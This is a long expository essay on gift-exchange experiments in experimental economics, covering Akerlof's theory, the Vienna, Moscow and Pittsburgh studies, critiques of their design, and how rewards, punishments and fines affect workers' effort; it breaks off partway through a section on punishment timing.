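# Positive and Negative Reciprocity in Gift-Exchange Experiments

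## The gift-exchange game and the two kinds of reciprocity

The gift-exchange game is a laboratory experiment in which people act as employers and workers for real money. An employer offers a wage, which a worker accepts or refuses. A worker who accepts then chooses how much effort to supply. Effort earns the employer money but costs the worker money, and no contract can enforce more than a small minimum. Economists have used the game since the early 1990s to study reciprocity, the readiness to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with harm, even at a cost to oneself. They have learned far more from it about repaying kindness than about retaliation, partly because of how they set up the rules.

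### The labour contract as a gift

The game takes its name from an argument about unemployment. In a textbook labour market, when more people want jobs than firms have to offer, wages fall until the two numbers match. Economists call the resulting wage the market-clearing wage. Some firms nevertheless pay more than this and turn away applicants who would accept the market-clearing wage. In *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, the economist George Akerlof (1982) looked for the reason in what workers give their employers in return.

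Akerlof's main example came from the sociologist George Homans, who had observed ten young women at a utility company in New England over six months. They worked as "cash posters", recording customers' payments on ledger cards. The company's standard was 300 cards an hour, and anyone who missed it got a mild rebuke. The women averaged 353, almost 18 per cent above the standard; the slowest managed 306 and the fastest 439. They gained nothing by working faster, since they all earned the same wage and promotion, which two of them had turned down, normally led to a more responsible job at the same pay.

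This is hard to explain if each side cared only about money and ease. If the faster women disliked the extra work, they could have slowed down to 300, and if they enjoyed it, the company could have demanded more without driving them away. Akerlof proposed that the two sides were exchanging gifts. The women gave work above the required minimum. The company paid more than they could have earned elsewhere and did not press the slower posters to speed up, which mattered to colleagues who had grown fond of them. The exchange is only partly one of gifts, since an unpaid worker will sue and a firm will dismiss someone who keeps missing the minimum. Above the minimum, custom governs the exchange, as it does with Christmas presents, and whoever gives less than the other side expects will probably get less back. Homans's account also hints that the posters may have held back some of their work at an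 earlier time, when they were on bad terms with management.

Akerlof and Janet Yellen later made the idea more precise in the fair wage-effort hypothesis. Workers compare their pay with a wage they consider fair, and their effort rises with pay only until pay reaches that wage. Paying more can therefore lower a firm's costs. Suppose a clerk who thinks 100 a day is fair processes ten files a day at that wage, but only six at a wage of 80. Each file then costs the firm 10 at the higher wage and more than 13 at the lower one. The firm has no reason to cut pay to 80, even if unemployed clerks would accept it, so they remain unemployed. Taken literally, the hypothesis is as much about resentment as about gratitude, since effort changes with pay only below the fair wage.

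Ten women in one office are too few to support a theory of unemployment, and Akerlof conceded that a more complicated conventional model, such as one with turnover costs, might also explain their behavior. In workplace studies generally, an outsider can rarely rule out that a hard worker hopes for some later advantage. In *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993) studied the question in the laboratory, where an experimenter can design the exchange so that workers have no later advantage to hope for.

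### The rules and the payoffs

The version described here comes from *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets* (1998). Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl ran the sessions with students in Vienna in 1991 and 1992. The students traded as "buyers" and "sellers" of a good whose quality the seller chose. The economists note that this can be read as a labour market, with the buyer as employer, the price as wage and the quality as effort.

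A round begins with an auction lasting three or four minutes. Employers announce wages, and any worker may accept any offer but cannot make a counter-offer. If no worker accepts an offer, the employer may raise it. Each employer can hire one worker and each worker can take one job. Workers outnumber employers (nine to six in the smallest sessions), so some workers are always left without a job. Players who make no deal earn nothing in that round. Once a worker accepts, the wage binds both sides. The worker then picks one of ten effort levels, from 0.1 to 1.0, and only that worker's employer learns the choice.

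The payoffs follow two formulas:

- employer's earnings = (v − w) × e
- worker's earnings = w − f − c(e)

Here w is the wage and e the effort. The constant v, which Fehr and colleagues set at 126, is what full effort is worth to the employer before wages. The constant f, set at 30, is a fixed cost that the worker bears by taking the job at all. The last term, c(e), is the cost of effort, and it climbs faster as effort increases:

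| Effort e | Cost c(e) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 18 |

All amounts are in Austrian schillings, each worth about ten US cents at the time. Everyone knew both formulas and all the numbers, and had to solve practice problems about their own and a partner's earnings before playing.

At a wage of 66 and an effort of 0.5, the employer earns (126 − 66) × 0.5 = 30 schillings, and the worker earns 66 − 30 − 6 = 30. At the minimum effort of 0.1, the worker would earn 36 and the employer 6. Choosing 0.5 over 0.1 costs the worker 6 schillings and gives the employer 24 more.

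Generous wages cost employers little in this design because effort multiplies the whole of (v − w) in the employer's earnings formula. An employer therefore bears only the fraction e of each schilling of wages, while the worker receives the schilling in full. Raising the wage from 30 to 66 gives the worker 36 more schillings, but if the worker still exerts minimum effort, the employer's earnings fall by only 3.6. Employers also could never lose money, since wages had to lie between 30 and 126. Fehr and colleagues ruled out losses on purpose because people behave differently when they fear a loss, which the experiment was not meant to study.

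### What selfish players would do

Game theorists solve this kind of game by backward induction. They work out the last decision first, and then what an earlier player who foresees it would do. Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other.

The worker decides last. An accepted wage is the worker's to keep regardless of effort, and any effort above 0.1 costs the worker money, so a selfish worker chooses 0.1 whether the wage is 30 or 120. A selfish employer foresees this and expects to earn (126 − w) × 0.1, which shrinks as the wage w rises. The employer therefore offers the lowest wage that anyone will take. At a wage of 30, a worker earns zero, the same as without a job, and might refuse out of indifference. To break the tie, the experimenters paid workers a commission of 4 schillings for each deal. The predicted outcome is a wage of 30 and an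 effort of 0.1. The employer earns 96 × 0.1 = 9.6 schillings, and the worker earns only the commission.

This outcome is the *selfish prediction*, or technically the subgame-perfect equilibrium. At no point in the game could either player earn more by choosing differently, given how the other will act from then on. Competition among workers also pushes toward this outcome. With more workers than jobs, an employer whose offer of 30 is refused can expect another worker to accept it.

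Both players could do much better than this. A wage of 87 and full effort would give each of them 39 schillings. But the worker moves last, and at that wage could earn 57 by choosing the minimum effort, which would leave the employer with 3.9. Charness, Fréchette and Kagel (2001), in *How Robust is Laboratory Gift Exchange?*, therefore class the game as a form of sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from cooperating, but the one who acts second gains more by not cooperating. In the Vienna sessions, employers paid far more than 30, and effort on average rose with the wage.

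### Reciprocity, altruism and repeated dealings

In *Fairness and Retaliation*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) define two terms for such behaviour. *Positive reciprocity* means giving something up to benefit someone who has been kind, and *negative reciprocity* means giving something up to harm someone who has been unkind, in both cases without expecting any future gain. A worker who responds to a wage of 66 with an effort of 0.5 because the wage seems generous shows positive reciprocity, at a cost of 6 schillings.

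The standard illustration of negative reciprocity is a different experiment, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who turns down 20 schillings out of 100 gives up 20 to deprive the proposer of 80. Fehr and Gächter report that responders very frequently reject offers below 30 per cent of the sum, in many countries and at high stakes. They also saw a consensus forming in 2000 that people are more inclined to punish harmful behaviour than to reward friendly behaviour. If so, an experiment that only lets workers reward leaves out the stronger inclination.

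Reciprocity depends on how the other person has behaved, whereas an altruist wants that person to have more regardless. The payoffs in the game help to distinguish the two. Raising effort from 0.1 to 0.2 always costs the worker 1 schilling, but it gives the employer 9.6 schillings at a wage of 30 and only 1.6 at a wage of 110. Each schilling the worker gives up therefore benefits the employer most when the wage is low. An altruistic worker would have good reason to help at low wages, though that worker would also be poorer and might feel less able to afford it. A reciprocal worker would provide extra effort only at high wages.

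Fehr and colleagues express the difference through a utility function, u(S, B), where S is the worker's own earnings and B is the employer's. An altruist's utility always rises with B, an envious person's always falls with B, and a selfish person's does not depend on B. A reciprocal worker's utility rises with B when the wage is high, but falls with B or does not depend on it when the wage is low.

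Formulated this way, the model includes earnings but not motives. In the worked example, an effort of 0.5 leaves both players with exactly 30 schillings. A worker who dislikes unequal payoffs, a preference economists call *inequality aversion*, might choose 0.5 for that reason alone, without considering whether the employer meant well. Positive reciprocity would make effort rise with the wage, but observing that pattern does not establish why people behave that way.

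When two people deal with each other repeatedly, even a perfectly selfish person might play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying whatever the partner did last. This looks like reciprocity because it answers favours with favours and harm with harm, but a selfish person does it to get better treatment later. Fehr and Gächter reserve the word reciprocity for responses that people make even when they can expect no such benefit.

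To isolate these responses, experimenters try to create a *one-shot interaction*, in which two players will not knowingly meet again. The Vienna subjects played eight rounds, but employers and workers sat in different rooms, communicated by telephone through the experimenters, and never learned whom they had dealt with. An employer who had received high effort could not find that worker again to reward them with a higher wage. Workers might still have worked hard to keep employers in general well disposed, so that wages stayed high for all. Fehr and colleagues point out that workers with this aim would have had to supply high effort at every wage, even low ones, because responding to a low wage with low effort would only have made employers less generous. Workers instead varied their effort with the wage they were offered.

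### Best replies, corners and interiors

Other experiments on reciprocity have the same structure but no wages or jobs, so more general terms are useful. The *leader*, or first mover, acts first. The *follower*, or second mover, sees the leader's choice and responds. In the gift-exchange game, the employer is the leader and the worker is the follower. The follower's *best reply* is the choice that earns the follower the most money, given what the leader did.

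Experimenters can use the best reply as a benchmark because they can calculate it from the payoff table. They could not use Akerlof and Yellen's fair wage this way, since they cannot look up what a given worker considers fair. *Excess effort* is the effort a worker chooses minus the best-reply effort. Whether it is positive or negative, the worker gives up money. Positive excess effort benefits the employer, which suggests reward, while negative excess effort hurts the employer, which suggests punishment.

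In the game Fehr and colleagues designed, the best reply to every wage is an effort of 0.1, the lowest allowed. The selfish prediction is therefore a *corner equilibrium*, meaning that it lies at the edge of the allowed choices, so excess effort can never be negative. A worker angered by a wage of 30 and a worker who only wants to save money both choose 0.1.

In an *interior equilibrium*, the selfish prediction lies inside the range of allowed choices, so a worker can depart from it in either direction. In *The Robustness of Laboratory Gift Exchange*, Engelmann and Ortmann (2002) built such a game by letting the worker's pay rise with effort up to a point. Effort runs from 1.0 to 3.0, and the selfish prediction is 1.8. A worker who chooses more out of gratitude or less out of anger earns less than at 1.8.

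## What workers did when wages rose: the experiments of Fehr and colleagues

Workers in the Vienna game could depart from the selfish prediction only by giving more effort, and many did. The experiment Fehr and colleagues published in 1993 used much the same rules as the later version described above. Employers offered well above the market-clearing wage because they expected good work in return, and on average they got it. After twelve rounds, the average wage was still significantly higher than the lowest wage a selfish worker would accept.

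High wages alone do not prove that employers were paying for reciprocity. Employers might be altruists, feel bound by a norm of fair division, or fear that workers would refuse a low offer, as responders do in the ultimatum game. To separate these motives from the hope of extra effort, Fehr and colleagues (1998) added a second market in which workers had no way to return a gift.

### A market without gifts

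Each of the four sessions had eight rounds of the gift-exchange game and eight rounds of this control market, with the same people in both. In the control market the experimenters fixed effort at its maximum, so a worker had nothing to decide after accepting a wage. A filled job was worth 246 schillings to the employer and cost the worker 210, so the wage determined how they divided the remaining 36 schillings. In the gift-exchange game the wage could be anywhere from 30 to 126 schillings, a range of 96. Fehr and colleagues therefore compared the two markets by the worker's share, which is the wage's distance from the bottom of its range as a fraction of the whole range.

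In the control market, employers paid an average wage of 215, close to the minimum of 210, which gave workers a share of 0.14. Of the 211 deals, 53 were at exactly the minimum. In the gift-exchange game, where workers chose their own effort, the same employers paid 74 on average, a share of 0.46, and only 4 of 213 deals were at the minimum of 30. Two sessions began with the control market and two with the game. The workers' share jumped when a session moved from the control to the game and dropped when it moved the other way. In every session, the gap between the markets was wider in the last rounds than in the first, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the high wages.

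Fear of refusal does not explain them either, because of how the experimenters chose the numbers. Take a worker who receives the same share *s* in both markets and supplies minimum effort in the gift-exchange game:

- control market: the worker earns 36*s* and the employer 36(1 − *s*)
- gift-exchange game: the worker earns 96*s* and the employer 9.6(1 − *s*)

For the same share, the worker ends up richer and the employer poorer in the gift-exchange game than in the control market. Even an envious worker, who refuses low wages to avoid enriching the employer, would therefore accept a smaller share in the game. Employers concerned only about refusals had no reason to pay a larger share in the game, but the share employers actually paid was more than three times as large as in the control market.

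The comparison is also relevant to Akerlof's question about unemployment. On 107 occasions, a worker failed to find a job in a round of the gift-exchange game. Each time, the worker had accepted a smaller share in the control market than the average share employers paid in that round. In 72 cases, the worker had accepted less than the lowest share paid in that round. These workers would have been glad to work at the going wage, but employers did not cut wages to the level the workers would have accepted.

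### How much effort a higher wage bought

Workers usually chose the minimum effort of 0.1 when wages were low. All ten deals at wages from 30 to 39 involved different workers, and every one of them chose the minimum. In the 22 deals at wages from 40 to 49, workers chose 0.1 in 16 and 0.2 in four. An altruist could have helped an employer at the lowest cost at these wages, so altruism toward employers in general cannot explain what workers did at higher wages. Carelessness cannot explain it either, because careless workers would have exceeded the minimum at low wages too.

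Effort rose with the wage. Fehr and colleagues fitted a line to all 213 deals, using a method that allows for the limits on effort at 0.1 and 1.0. Each additional 10 schillings in wages came with roughly 0.1 more effort, which is one step on the scale. On this line, effort rises above the minimum at a wage of about 53 and reaches about 0.3 at the average wage of 74. A typical worker therefore gave a modest gift in return, well short of the full effort that would have maximized the two players' joint earnings.

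It was enough to repay the employer in some sessions but not in others. The selfish prediction was that the employer would earn 9.6 schillings. The table gives the estimates for each session and what employers actually earned per round.

| Session | Extra effort per 10 schillings of wage | Wage at which effort starts to rise | Most profitable wage beyond that point | Employers' average earnings |
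|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 16.81 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 45.4 | 80.8 | 16.34 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 90.7 | 104.9 | 8.37 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 48.3 | 82.6 | 20.82 |

Fehr and colleagues conclude that workers' reciprocity made high wages profitable, and in three of the sessions employers did earn far more than 9.6. In session 3 they earned less, because workers held back effort until wages were above 90, which left employers little profit. An employer in that session would probably have earned more by offering 30, if anyone had accepted. The evidence that workers respond to wages is therefore stronger than the evidence that high wages are profitable, since profit also depends on how high wages must be before workers respond.

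### Reciprocal and selfish workers

The averages combine workers who behaved quite differently. One worker in the first session responded to wages of 80, 85, 90 and 95 with efforts of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Another worker in the same session chose an effort of 0.3 at a wage of 55, then chose the minimum in each of the next four rounds at wages between 75 and 85.

Fehr and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between wage and effort for each of their 40 workers. The correlation is 1 if a worker's effort always rises with the wage, and 0 if the two are unrelated. It was above 0.25 for 28 workers, at or close to zero for nine, and negative for three. Only 13 of the 28 correlations above 0.25 were statistically significant, but 12 of those 28 workers had made fewer than five deals, too few for any pattern to reach significance. The nine workers near zero were not all selfish. One made only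 two deals, both at a wage of 46, and gave the minimum effort each time, as a reciprocal worker might also have done. Another was offered wages of 92 and 100 and gave an effort of 0.5 for both.

Later experiments had similar results. Fehr and Gächter (1998) wrote that the vast majority of subjects seemed to be either reciprocal or selfish. Two years later, *Fairness and Retaliation* put the share of reciprocal subjects at 40 to 66 per cent in several studies and the share of fully selfish subjects at 20 to 30 per cent.

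High wages remain profitable despite a selfish minority of that size. An employer who pays 74 in the Vienna game needs an average effort of only about 0.18 to earn the 9.6 schillings predicted when everyone is selfish. If 30 per cent of workers always choose an effort of 0.1, the others need to average 0.22. The employer cannot tell which kind of worker will accept, but over several rounds the reciprocal workers make up for the selfish ones.

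### Other markets and higher stakes

Competition usually lowers wages because unemployed workers offer to work for less, but the Vienna auction did not allow such offers. Ernst Fehr and Armin Falk (1999) kept the payoffs essentially the same but used a double auction, in which both workers and employers can propose wages. Engelmann and Ortmann, who are critical of much of this literature, compared the results and saw no qualitative difference in trust or reciprocity between the two kinds of auction.

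Another variation removed competition. Fehr and colleagues describe an experiment from 1994 in which ten employers met ten workers over ten rounds, each pair exactly once. The employer made one offer, and if the worker refused it, both earned nothing. Workers again responded to high wages with high effort. They received 40 to 45 per cent of the surplus on average, as workers did in a competitive market run for comparison. Since no pair met twice, workers had nothing to gain from building a good reputation, either for themselves or for workers as a group.

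A more common doubt about laboratory generosity is that it costs so little. The Vienna subjects earned the equivalent of about 33 dollars in three hours, and people might be more selfish with larger sums. In *Do High Stakes and Competition Undermine Fairness?*, Fehr, Fischbacher and Tougareva (2002) ran the experiment in Moscow, where they could afford to pay sums that were large relative to the subjects' incomes. The subjects, tested in the spring of 1994, were 120 students from a college that mainly trained engineers. Their median income was slightly less than 17 dollars a month.

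The experimenters ran eight sessions, each with nine workers, six employers and ten rounds. The payoffs resembled those in Vienna, with possible wages from 20 to 120 units of experimental money. A unit was worth 2 US cents in four sessions and 20 cents in the other four. Students in the high-stakes sessions earned 40 to 50 dollars for about two hours, which was two to three months' income for roughly two thirds of them. The experimenters' assistants, who had regular jobs at the Russian Academy of Sciences, earned about 30 dollars a month.

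Wages did not differ between the two stake levels, and at both, employers typically paid about three times the 20 predicted if everyone were selfish. Fehr and colleagues also ran a control market with fixed effort at normal stakes, where 86 per cent of wages were below 40, whereas about three quarters of wages in the gift-exchange sessions were above 50. Russian students at normal stakes behaved much like Austrian students with the same payoffs, so there is no sign that the Moscow students were unusually fair-minded.

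The effort results are less reassuring than the summary in the paper, which calls the differences between the two conditions small. At normal stakes, 10 more units of wage went with 0.094 more effort. At high stakes they went with 0.048, about half as much. The two lines cross at a wage of about 56, so at ordinary wages effort looks much the same:

| Wage | Estimated effort, normal stakes | Estimated effort, high stakes |
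|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

When the stakes were raised tenfold, workers put in somewhat more effort for low wages and somewhat less for high ones. Effort depended considerably less on the wage, so reciprocity weakened but did not disappear. Workers did not become more selfish overall, and in the last round those playing for high stakes gave slightly more than before.

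The Moscow experiment tested only reward. Fehr and colleagues cite an ultimatum game by Lisa Cameron (1999) for punishment at comparable stakes, in which subjects could earn three months' income. Proposers offered as much as they did at low stakes, and responders rejected offers a little less often.

### Students, managers and payoff tables

Most of the early subjects were European students. Hannan, Kagel and Moser (2001), in *Partial Gift Exchange in an Experimental Labor Market*, repeated the experiment at the University of Pittsburgh with undergraduates and MBA students, who typically had some years of full-time work experience. They used the effort costs from Vienna and the lowest wage of 20 from the Moscow design, and usually had ten employers and twelve workers.

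Both groups gave more effort at higher wages, but not to the same degree. The MBA students' average effort was above 0.36 in each of the three highest wage brackets, about equal to or higher than that of Austrian students. The undergraduates' average never rose above 0.27 in any bracket, and at every wage level they gave the minimum effort at least 48 per cent of the time. Some workers might have given even less if they could, since the fitted lines for both groups fall below the minimum at the lowest wages.

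Much of the gap between the undergraduates and the MBA students came from workers who ignored the wage. Hannan and colleagues found that 39 per cent of the undergraduates and 6 per cent of the MBA students gave minimum effort in every round or all but one. These proportions fall on either side of the 20 to 30 per cent that Fehr and Gächter reported for fully selfish subjects, so that range should not be treated as universal. Even with these workers excluded, the MBA students gave more effort than the undergraduates at high wages.

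Raising the wage from the twenties to the sixties brought an undergraduate employer about 4.5 more units of experimental money per round, or 28 cents. Undergraduate employers seem to have noticed how small this gain was. They paid wages similar to those of MBA employers in the first two rounds, then cut them. Over the whole experiment, among employers with the same productivity as in Moscow, undergraduates paid 45.0 on average and MBA students paid 59.4. The average in a comparable Austrian experiment was 58.7.

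Hannan and colleagues attribute the difference to work experience. They argue that American undergraduates have mostly held minimum-wage jobs, where workers put in minimal effort, while MBA students have worked in offices where good pay comes with an expectation of more effort. Lynn Hannan found some direct support for this in a separate experiment with MBA students at the same university. Students with above-median professional experience gave an average effort of 0.372, compared with 0.263 for those below the median.

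Colleagues suggested other explanations for the MBA students' greater effort. MBA students might be more strategic and work hard only to keep wages up, but then effort should have collapsed in the final rounds, and it hardly fell. They might be a closer-knit group, but most of their sessions took place in the first two months of the programme, before they knew each other well. Gary Charness ran a similar experiment at Berkeley, where his subjects gave about as much effort as Austrians did, although he estimated that only about 15 per cent of them were graduate students. Hannan and colleagues concede that this result does not entirely fit the work-experience explanation, and point out that Berkeley students may have come from different backgrounds. Because there were only three undergraduate sessions, all at one university, work experience is only a plausible explanation.

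Hannan and colleagues also let employers attach a request for a particular effort to the wage, which the worker was free to ignore. Workers fell short of the request about three quarters of the time, but the undergraduates gave more effort than before at wages above 48. The MBA students' overall effort did not change. Hannan and colleagues suggest that undergraduates learned from the request that an employer who pays well expects more in return, which the MBA students already knew. If so, some of the undergraduates' apparent selfishness came from not knowing this custom.

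The Pittsburgh experiment also bears on what workers count as a gift. Half the employers were less productive than the others, so a given wage took a larger share of what they could earn. Workers could see this but did not reward them for it. This result is hard to interpret because effort was also worth less to these employers. At a wage of 60, an additional 0.1 of effort earned a productive employer 6 units and a less productive one only 3. Workers may therefore have appreciated the sacrifice but seen less point in repaying it.

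Gift exchange also depends on how experimenters present the payoffs. Charness, Fréchette and Kagel gave some of their subjects a comprehensive table of earnings with the instructions. According to Engelmann and Ortmann, this sharply reduced gift exchange among American undergraduates. The table did not change the payoffs, so it should not have affected players who fully understood the game and cared only about outcomes. Perhaps some subjects who give high effort without a table don't realise how much money they are giving up. Or perhaps the table makes people treat the game as an arithmetic problem rather than a dealing between two people.

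The practice problems in Vienna only partly answer the first possibility, because subjects could solve a few exercises without seeing at a glance that 0.1 pays best at every wage. The Pittsburgh experiment helps more because Hannan and colleagues gave all their subjects payoff tables. The tables may be one reason why the undergraduates gave so little, but the MBA students had the same tables and still gave as much as Austrians. A table can evidently weaken gift exchange, but it does not eliminate it in every group. Charness and colleagues called for the same test with European students, who provided most of the original evidence.

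### Cheap effort and riskless offers

Engelmann and Ortmann make the most sweeping criticism, arguing that the payoffs in the 1993 design made cooperation too attractive. Effort cost workers little, and the employer could receive up to 12 for every 1 the worker gave up, a gain of 1,100 per cent. Even at the top of the effort scale, the employer received 4 for every 1, a gain of 300 per cent. At those rates, people might give up money to benefit a stranger without feeling any strong obligation to repay a kindness.

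In the 1998 version, the terms were less generous at the wages employers usually paid. At a wage of 74, the first step above minimum effort cost the worker 1 schilling and the last step cost 3, and each brought the employer 5.2. Helping was still cheap relative to the employer's gain, which may well explain how much workers gave once they were willing to give at all. It cannot explain why effort rose with the wage, because help was cheapest relative to that gain at low wages, where workers gave almost nothing.

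The Moscow experiment partly answers this objection. In the high-stakes sessions, full effort cost a worker 3.60 dollars in a single round, a nontrivial sum at about a fifth of the median student's monthly income. But multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplied the employer's gain from that effort by ten, so the ratio between the worker's sacrifice and the employer's gain stayed the same.

Engelmann and Ortmann also object that employers could be generous without risk. An employer in the 1998 game who offered 74 instead of 30 risked at most 4.4 schillings, and came out ahead if the worker chose an effort of only 0.2. Because of the rule against losses, high wages in these experiments are weak evidence of trust, since even an employer who thought most workers selfish might have tried one. The objection is weaker when applied to the workers. They responded to the wage, even though they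 had less to be grateful for if they understood how little a generous employer was risking.

Subjects might also behave well because an experimenter is watching. Fehr and colleagues reply that their subjects did not seem embarrassed to look greedy. Workers on low wages chose the minimum effort in full view of the experimenters, and employers in the control market drove wages down to the floor. They also cite an experiment by Joyce Berg and colleagues (1995) in which subjects reciprocated substantially even though the experimenters could observe only aggregate results.

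Mary Rigdon (2002) made the cost of effort more than trivial and increased the social distance between workers and the experimenter, to whom workers in the classic studies had to report their choices. According to Engelmann and Ortmann, effort in her experiment was significantly below what employers wanted, which they regard as contradicting much of the earlier evidence. However, the MBA students in Pittsburgh also gave less effort than employers requested in 74 per cent of cases, and their effort still rose clearly with the wage. Rigdon's result is therefore stronger evidence against the view that gift exchange can secure the effort employers want than against the existence of reciprocity. Because she changed both the cost of effort and the degree of privacy, it is also unclear which made the difference.

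## Employers who can reward or punish workers after seeing their effort

In the games described so far, the employer cannot respond after the worker chooses an effort level, even if the employer paid well and got the minimum in return. *Reciprocity as a Contract Enforcement Device* (Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Gächter, 1997) compares a game of this kind with one in which the employer sees the worker's effort and can then pay to raise or lower the worker's income.

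### Adding a third stage

Each session had six employers and eight workers. An employer offered a binding wage and, as in Pittsburgh, a non-binding request for effort. Effort ran from 1 to 10, and the payoffs were simpler than in Vienna:

- employer's earnings = 10e − w
- worker's earnings = w − c(e)

The cost of effort c(e) is zero at an effort of 1 and rises with effort, so a selfish worker is again predicted to choose the minimum. Unlike in Vienna, a generous employer could lose money. An employer who paid 30 and received an effort of 1 would lose 20.

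In the two-stage version, only workers could respond to what employers had done. Fehr and Gächter report that employers requested an average effort of 7 and offered wages that gave workers 44 per cent of the joint earnings. Workers supplied an average effort of 4.4. They fell short of the request in 83 per cent of deals, though in about three quarters of those cases they gave more than the minimum effort.

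The three-stage version differed only in that the employer, after seeing the worker's effort, could spend tokens (the experiment's money) to change the worker's income. Each token spent raised or lowered that income by 2.5 tokens, so taking 10 tokens from a worker cost the employer 4. A selfish employer would never spend anything at this stage, so the prediction for selfish players is the same in both versions.

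Employers did spend money, and workers behaved very differently:

| What the worker did | Share of deals | Employer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Gave less than requested | 26% | Punished in 68% of these cases |
| Gave exactly what was requested | 36% | Rewarded in 41% of these cases |
| Gave more than requested | 38% | Rewarded in 70% of these cases |

The share of workers who fell short of the effort requested dropped from 83 to 26 per cent, even though employers asked for slightly more than before. Because so few workers fell short, employers rewarded more often than they punished. The figures in the table imply that they paid to reward workers in about 41 per cent of all deals and to punish them in about 18 per cent.

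The employers' spending is direct evidence of reciprocity, but the workers' extra effort is not, because a completely selfish worker would also work hard if enough employers seemed likely to reward or punish them. Fehr and Gächter make this point too, and argue that reciprocity can enforce contracts because reciprocal employers can discipline selfish workers who don't know which kind of employer they face.

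Total earnings rose by 40 per cent, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Fehr and Gächter attribute the gain to higher effort. But rewards can also raise total earnings directly, because the worker receives 2.5 tokens for each token the employer gives up. Employers gained the power to reward and the power to punish at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the extra effort came from hope of a reward and how much from fear of punishment.

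### Fines written into the contract

An employer can also threaten a fine before the worker chooses how much effort to make. Unlike in the third stage, the worker knows the penalty in advance, and the employer gains money by collecting the fine, so even a selfish employer would enforce it.

*Reciprocity and economics* (Fehr and Gächter, 1998) describes contracts under which workers paid a fine if the experimenters verified that their effort was below the employer's request. Even the largest permitted fine would have raised a selfish worker's effort only from 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale that went up to 1.0. To compare equally generous offers, Fehr and Gächter grouped contracts by how much the worker would gain from accepting. In every group, average effort was lower with fines than without.

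Fehr and Gächter later tested stronger fines, with effort measured on a scale from 1 to 10. The experimenters detected a shortfall with a probability of one third, so a fine of 30 would cost a shirking worker 10 on average. At the maximum fine, a worker who cared only about their own average earnings would choose an effort of 4. Fines still went with lower effort, except when the worker stood to gain little from the contract. Workers gave little under stingy contracts even without fines, so there was little goodwill to lose. When generous contracts had no fines, workers often gave far more effort than a fine could have enforced.

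Economists call this loss of voluntary effort *crowding out*. Fehr and Gächter suggest that a threat creates hostility and distrust, so workers no longer want to repay a good wage. The wording of the instructions is unlikely to have caused this loss, since they used the term "price deduction" instead of "fine".

Employers nevertheless had a selfish reason to use fines, because they saved more on wages than they lost from reduced effort. They threatened the maximum fine in most contracts and offered lower wages. Workers lost more than employers gained, so the two sides together earned less.

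### Effort after the incentives end

The early experiments left open whether the damage lasts once employers can no longer use fines. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) investigated this in eight experiments with 500 first-year students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. Workers chose an effort from 1 to 20, and each step cost them 7 and brought the employer 35. Under some contracts, the employer could only offer a fixed wage and request an effort. Under others, the employer could add a fine of up to 80 for falling short of the request or a bonus of up to 80 for meeting it.

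Unlike in the earlier experiments, a worker who fell short always paid the fine or missed the bonus. An effort of 12 cost the worker 77, so a penalty of 80 was just enough to make that effort worthwhile. An effort of 13 cost 84, and no permitted penalty could enforce it, so any effort from 13 to 20 depended on the worker's goodwill.

Most of the experiments had two or three phases of ten rounds each. The table shows average effort when employers and workers were paired at random in every round. It combines fines and bonuses because effort did not differ significantly between them.

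| Order of contracts | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wages throughout | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Incentives, then fixed wages | 6.3 | 1.8 | – |
| Fixed wages, incentives, fixed wages | 5.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

Incentives raised effort while they lasted, contrary to Fehr and Gächter's earlier result. This is probably because workers' effort under fixed wages was only 4 or 5 out of 20, so incentives had less goodwill to displace. But once the incentives ended, effort fell below the level in groups that had never had them. The fall was sharpest for people who had started with incentives. For those who had started with fixed wages, the gap in the third phase was about 1.2, small enough that it could have been due to chance.

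Workers who gave more than the minimum still repaid good wages, and their effort rose with the wage about as steeply as before. In one comparison, an extra 100 in wages went with about 3.4 more steps of effort. The main change was that employers offered less. Gächter and colleagues found that wages after the incentive phase depended on how much effort workers had supplied during it, so some employers seem to have concluded that workers would not repay a generous offer. Workers were also more likely to choose the minimum at a given wage, at least when they had started with incentives.

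Workers in fixed pairs, in which the same employer and worker met in every round, gave much more effort, averaging above 12 in every phase. Incentives had little effect on their effort while in force, but in the third phase the pairs that had been given incentives averaged 12.6, compared with 16.9 in pairs that had only ever had fixed wages. Employers in a lasting relationship need no special tool to respond to effort, because they can change the next wage. In *When No Bad Deed Goes Punished*, Davies and Fafchamps (2020) observed this among students in the UK, whose wage offers rewarded high effort and punished low effort. Self-interest could also explain such wage changes, so they are weaker evidence of reciprocity than tokens spent in a final stage.

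### When the threat of punishment lowers effort

Fines and third-stage punishments differ in timing, strength and who gets the money. In *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015) varied timing and strength separately. Their subjects were 216 undergraduates at Williams College in the United States, who played ten rounds with changing partners, five as employer and five as worker. Choices were anonymous, even to the experimenters.

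The employer first paid a wage of 20 to 90 points. The worker chose an effort of 0, 1, 2 or 3, at a cost of 0, 4, 10 or 18 points, and each unit of effort earned the employer 30 points. In most treatments, the employer also listed how many punishment tokens, up to five, to buy at each possible effort, and paid one point for each token used. A weak token took one point from the worker and a strong token took three. In some treatments the worker saw the list before choosing an effort, and in others only afterwards. In a final treatment, the employer made no list and chose a punishment after seeing the worker's effort.

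An employer can use five weak tokens to take 5 points from an idle worker, which is enough to make an effort of 1 more profitable for the worker than idleness, but not an effort of 2. Five strong tokens can take 15 points, which is enough for an effort of 2. No list can make an effort of 3 the worker's most profitable choice.

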